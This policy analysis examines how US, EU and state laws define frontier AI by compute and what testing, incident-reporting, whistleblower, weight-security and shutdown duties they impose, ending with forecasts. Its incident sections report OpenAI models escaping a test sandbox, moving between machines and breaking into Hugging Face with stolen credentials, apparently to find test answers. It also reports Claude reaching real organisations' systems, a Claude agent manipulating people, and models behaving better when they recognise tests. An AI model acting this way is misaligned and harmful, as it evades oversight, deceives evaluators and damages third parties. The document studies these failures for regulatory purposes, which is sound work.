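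Training on another model's output, known as distillation, saves even more compute. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues took an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters and trained it further on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or roughly 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. When they also forced the model to write longer reasoning, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on sets of competition mathematics problems. The Commission's guidelines count the compute a developer spends generating training data, but a developer that buys answers from someone else's model supplies hardly any of the compute behind them.

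*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text after the first stage of training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for answers that a program or a person marks as good.

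California's definition includes the reinforcement learning done after the main training run, which helps only if developers use a lot of compute for it. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on turning V3 into its reasoning model R1, about 5 percent of the cost of V3's main training run. R1 scored 80 percent on a difficult American school mathematics competition, up from V3's 39 percent. Some companies have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, so California's count should work better for their models than for R1.

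Developers and users can also use more compute when they run a model. If a model solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts and a program can check the answers, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute to run the model. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023 that developers could reduce training compute roughly tenfold this way. Each answer then becomes more expensive, which discourages use by millions of people but would not stop one well-funded attacker. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code all leave out the compute used to run models.

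Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around the time developers adopted both methods. Developers adopted the two methods within a few months of each other, so the methods' effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's measures, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration. Recent training may have helped less on these tasks because a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools.

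### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures measure how well each of 13 models since GPT-3.5 predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute, so progress should have slowed.

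If better methods caused the acceleration, a compute threshold is losing its meaning faster than before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who thinks efficiency gains account for much of recent progress. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then quickly enlarged its training runs. A compute threshold would reflect the larger runs but not the research, and loss figures alone cannot separate their effects.

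Anthropic's disclosure is more direct evidence about the 10^26 threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Kaplan's article also puts most of the company's recent frontier models at no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many considerably lower. A colleague at Anthropic confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning. A reply to backslashN argues that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still exceed the threshold. SB 53 covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP, but its duties for each frontier model do not apply to models below the threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art.

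### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence. The California experts advised against using compute alone and concluded that it might work best as an "initial filter" to pick out developers who deserve a closer look. Such a filter can flag some developers unnecessarily and miss others, as long as a later step corrects those mistakes.

The AI Act provides such steps. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without full approval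 by the European Parliament. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Its drafters therefore knew that the threshold would become outdated, and choosing it was not a technical misunderstanding. They did not mention the compute used to run a model, which mattered much less when they agreed on the text in 2023.

SB 53 does not let officials designate individual models for regulation. If Californian officials learned of a dangerous model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, they could not bring it under the law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. But it can only recommend changes, which the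 legislature would have to enact.

Modified models need a rule of their own, since many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The Commission's guidelines treat the adapting company as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original's training did. If the original took 3×10^25 FLOP, the company becomes responsible once it uses more than 10^25. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. This sensibly spares a firm that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about its products. But it would also miss changes like the one Simon Lermen and colleagues made in 2023, when they removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for less than $200. The equivalent test in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* required more than $10 million of fine-tuning,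 so it would have missed this too.

### Testing capability or company size instead

A law could refer to capability directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition adjusts as the best models improve, and it covers models that perform well despite using little training compute. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, and the answer would depend partly on what competitors released. The definition would also stop covering a model that can help someone attack a power grid once it fell more than a year behind the best, even though it could still help with such an attack.

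Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so to compare developers, a regulator would need common test data that none of them had trained on.

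Company size is easier to check, because accountants already audit revenue. But Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product, so SB 53 would require only the law's lighter report if the company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, is meant to cover such companies by also counting valuations above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, or more than 500 employees in AI work. The California experts thought thresholds based only on the developer's characteristics were generally undesirable. A small team can build a powerful model, and a large retailer may use AI only for low-risk tasks such as recommending products.

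Some duties may not need a compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes state recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Such standards would remove the need to choose a threshold, but they would also bring back the burden on small developers that the threshold was meant to prevent.

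### How quickly the thresholds will age

GPT-4 was probably the first model to exceed 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They assumed that training runs would keep growing, but judging by Anthropic's figures, some developers seem to be getting more from smaller runs instead.

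*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind the largest models has doubled about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold in about 27 months. So within roughly two years, a threshold set at the level of the largest models covers many models that are no longer exceptional, while developers can match the capability of the models it was written for with a tenth of the compute, which falls below the threshold.

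Raising the compute threshold reduces only the excess coverage, and it lets a larger number of capable models escape the rule. A moving threshold has the same weakness, although it keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

By this measure, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations no longer marked the frontier by 2025, though the Commission can still use it as a filter. The states' threshold of 10^26 is newer but already appears to miss some important models. Pachocki thinks training methods could start improving much faster as early as 2027, partly because of AI's own contributions. If the compute needed for a given level of performance then halved every three months instead of every eight, it would fall tenfold in ten months, which is less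 time than California allows between reviews.

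## Testing and reporting duties for frontier AI developers

A compute threshold determines only which developers a law covers. The law's duties assume, to varying degrees, that developers can find out what a model can do before it harms anyone. California's first proposal relied heavily on that assumption, much more than the laws now in force do.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million of damage. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, complained that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist".

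Sherman had a point about tests. A model that helps with 0.3 percent of requests for help with an attack would still refuse all 1,000 requests in a test about one time in twenty. Attackers also try things that the testers did not think of. In August 2024 legislators changed the phrase to "reasonable care". That standard concerns what a sensible developer would have done, which courts are used to judging.

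The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), still made heavy demands. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down promptly. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If the compute cost $140 million, the maximum fines would be $14 million and $42 million.

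After Governor Newsom's veto, the experts he consulted advised the state in June 2025 to start with disclosure. They recommended that companies publish their safety practices and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows much of that advice. It drops the vetoed bill's requirements that developers be able to shut down their models and hire auditors, along with its duties for cluster operators. Developers must describe how they look for catastrophic risk and may not make materially false statements about it.

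Only some of these changes corrected a technical mistake. "Reasonable assurance" had already been removed before the veto. The shutdown duty in the final 2024 text applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so developers could have met it. In July 2025 the new bill still included audits, to start in 2030, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Some last concessions, listed in a later analysis on the California Legislature's site, were not required by how models work. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and companies' assessments of models they use internally became confidential.

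### The duties in late 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Apart from its audit requirement, it closely resembles the laws of California and New York, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary but sets out how developers can meet binding duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

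| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the Commission, summary published if needed |
| Capability tests | Developer's choice, results summarised | Much as in California | Much as in California | Required for four kinds of risk |
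| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Usually independent evaluators |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Whistleblowers | Safety staff | General labour law | Safety staff | General EU directive |
| Unreleased weights | Describe protection | Describe protection | Describe protection | Meet a stated security goal |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

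### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The duty to publish one assumes that a company can name the dangerous abilities in advance and that it will then act as it said. The first assumption has held up fairly well. The leading companies published frameworks before any law required them, and these mostly cover the same dangers, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

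KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. California's SB 53 permits this. For example, a company that promised to pause once a model could attack a power grid unaided can change "will pause" to "will consider pausing" if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because these are much harder to enforce than precise ones.

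The American Enterprise Institute defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Detailed rules on testing probably would fall behind, but that is a weaker argument for letting each company decide how much danger is acceptable.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the state Senate approved, gives the auditor unredacted documents and bars developers from tying the fee to the audit's result. But it lets developers forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. The audit improves on New York City's hiring audits because a company cannot escape it by changing how it uses its software. However, auditors will confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*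 (2026) puts it, so a company with weak standards could pass every year.

### What capability tests can predict

Evaluators usually test a model for a dangerous ability by removing or getting around its refusals, giving it suitable tools, setting it tasks and comparing the results with a limit the developer has chosen. The method assumes that success on the tasks predicts what people could do with the model outside the laboratory.

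An AI model can beat experts on a written biology test without making novices competent in the laboratory. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues set difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. That summer, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of harmless laboratory tasks that resemble such work. Four of those with AI models (about 5 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of those with only the internet (nearly 7 percent). With so few people finishing, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit, and the models of 2026 are much stronger.

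Cyberattacks are different, because tests of hacking run on the same kind of machine as real hacking. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into a real company's systems. The tests had measured a real ability, but OpenAI had not learned from them that the models would leave the test.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises four tests out of five, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Developers can make tests more realistic or look inside the model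 for signs that it recognises a test, but a law that accepts any test result will also accept results from unrealistic tests.

Outside evaluators could check for this if they had enough time and access. METR had about three weeks with o3 before its release in 2025. The EU Code normally requires independent evaluators. California only requires a large developer to state how much third parties were involved, so a developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

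### The federal scheme and its secret benchmark

The American government has tested models before release for some years. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this under voluntary agreements with the major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

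The order uses direct tests of ability, which avoids the problems of counting compute, and applies them in the field where they seem most reliable. Secrecy is useful because a published benchmark could help attackers and let developers train for it, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing which models the scheme covers. The administration finished the framework in August but had still not released it by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

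It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The order disclaims any mandatory licence, and Just Security argued that courts would stop one that had no basis in statute. Export controls do have a statutory basis. Two weeks after the June controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly only after official approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports its account of the GPT-5.6 launch.

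### Incidents that nobody had to report

A duty to report incidents works only if the developer notices them and the legal definition covers the ones that matter. Events in the summer of 2026 tested both conditions.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions on its systems within hours. Days later OpenAI said its own models had done it. KQED reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and put the models on machines whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

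California did not require OpenAI to report this. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking rather than escape, so an official could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show deception and a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

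The vetoed SB 1047 had a better definition of a reportable incident. It included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if they demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. The Hugging Face attack probably fits that definition. New York's 2025 bill also covered events that had not yet caused harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's enacted law. Illinois cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours and kept California's definition. The EU Code comes nearer to covering the attack because it requires developers to report cyberattacks within five days, although it is less clear how that applies to a model still in testing.

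A reporting deadline is also useless until someone notices the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. *The Washington Post*, in an article listed by the AI Incident Database, reported that OpenAI staff had not noticed for weeks what their models had done in the spring. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Silicon Canals. A misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests had left the machines connected to the internet, although the testers had told Claude otherwise. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a company that checked only 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 2 percent chance of finding an incident.

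Outside testers have had escapes too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a Claude agent that manipulated people during a cyber test permitted by Britain's AI Security Institute. By late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers that had disclosed such failures. The others may have contained their systems well, or they may not have looked for failures. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by LawAI, wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. A duty to keep and search records of test runs would be at least as useful, because investigators can do little without those records.

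### Whistleblowers and stolen weights

Whistleblower laws are based on the assumption that someone inside a company will see a danger before outsiders do. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most people at AI companies, as the San Francisco Public Press points out. An engineer who maintains a package service might be the first to see strange traffic in its logs, but may have no safety role. Older California law protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, which is little help if the danger breaks no law. No public case has yet tested SB 53's protection.

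The weights of an unreleased model need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's filters. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights fills two terabytes, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying takes 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. Companies can therefore protect weights against ordinary thieves, though probably not against a determined foreign intelligence service. The escape at OpenAI is evidence of another weakness, because the models reached the internet from a network that OpenAI had believed closed. KQED did not report that any weights were copied.

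SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their model weights and to follow that description, while SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers. SB 53's weaker duty is easier to obey, and officials learn less from compliance about whether the weights are safe.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A polite email from a bank could be customer service or fraud, depending on whether the sender works there, and a model asked to write it has no access to that information. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that SB 1047 ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. If they are right, tests on a model alone will miss most harm, and duties should fall on whoever uses the model.

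This objection is persuasive for fraud, but less so for rare abilities that few other tools provide, because only the developer can measure those abilities before release and decide who gets access. SB 53 accounts for this difference by excluding risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for the objection. There was no customer, so a law that regulated only public use would not have covered it.

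However, the attack also supports part of the objection. The same models might have harmed nobody with their filters on and behind a service without the flaw. The failure came from a combination of model, instructions and network, and a test report on the model alone would have described little of that. This favours duties that cover a developer's internal use. SB 53 includes such duties, but the state receives only confidential summaries, normally every three months.

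### What a shutdown can reach

Congress is considering an AI Kill Switch Act, so the shutdown duty that California dropped may return. The June export controls unintentionally tested such a shutdown. The Brennan Center (2026) describes them as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress reports that they forced Fable and Mythos out of public access altogether, presumably because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Anthropic could withdraw the models because people used them through computers it controlled. It has since put newer Fable models on sale.

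Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer shut down every copy. It can stop its own service and cancel further training, and officials can ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but neither can disable copies on private disks. SB 1047 therefore limited "full shutdown" to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Early wording had been less clear, and developers of open models feared that they would have to disable other people's copies.

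A legislature that wants control over open models has to act before release, for example by requiring tests of what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Switching off even a closed model does not undo what it has already done. For example, an agent may have left programs running on someone else's server.

### The five tests and some predictions

The duties do well on the first two of the five tests and badly on outside checking and evasion.

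| Duty | Can people identify its object? | Does the duty fall on whoever controls it? | Can an outsider check? | Does it survive evasion? | Can the authorities revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes: a document | Yes: the developer | Partly: the text is public, the practice is not | No: the developer can rewrite it | Partly: the states need new laws |
| Capability tests | Partly: few agreed tests | Yes: the developer | Partly: mostly summaries | Partly: weak tests pass | Yes in the EU, slowly in the states |
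| Incident reports | No: most escapes do not count | Yes, if the developer notices | No: the developer holds the logs | No: not looking avoids the duty | Partly: by new law |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly: few staff qualify | Yes: the employer | Partly: through courts | No: contractors are outside it | Partly: by new law |
| Security of weights | Yes: a set of files | Yes, until release | No: the details are secret | Partly: not against the best spies | Partly: by new law |
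| Illinois audit | Yes: the framework | Yes: the developer | Partly: a redacted report | Partly: the developer sets the standard | Partly: by new law |
| Federal review | No: the benchmark is classified | Yes: the developer | No | Partly: refusal may bring export controls | Yes: by the president |
| Shutdown, as in SB 1047 | Yes: copies the developer controls | Yes: the developer | Yes: the service stops | No: published copies remain | Partly: by new law |

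These results suggest that companies will mostly comply with the duties, but that the duties will reveal less than their sponsors hope. The percentages are judgements and were not calculated with a model.

| Duty | Prediction | Confidence | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | By the end of 2027 a large developer weakens a published commitment and pays no fine for it | 85% | No commitment weakens, or a state fines a company for weakening one |
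| Capability tests | By the end of 2027 a developer admits that a released model had a dangerous ability its tests had missed | 70% | No such admission |
| Incident reports | California's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, counts fewer incidents than companies disclosed voluntarily in 2026 | 85% | It counts as many or more |
| Whistleblower protection | No court decides a case under SB 53's new protection before 2028 | 85% | A published ruling |
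| Security of weights | No state fines a developer for poor protection before 2029 unless a theft has become public first | 85% | A fine without a known theft |
| Illinois audit | Every audit published by the end of 2029 finds substantial compliance | 70% | One audit finds a serious failure |
| Federal review | The government does not publish its threshold before 2028 | 80% | Publication, or a leak that officials confirm |
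| Shutdown | Any American shutdown law passed before 2029 covers only copies that the developer controls | 85% | A law that makes developers disable downloaded copies |

The prediction about capability tests is among the least certain, because it depends on a company admitting an embarrassing mistake. If none does, that might mean the tests worked. Congress could also prove the predictions about the states wrong by overriding their laws, as the Trump administration has urged. As of June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no lawsuit by the administration against a state under its December 2025 order against state AI laws. By then, Illinois legislators of both parties had passed their bill almost unanimously.
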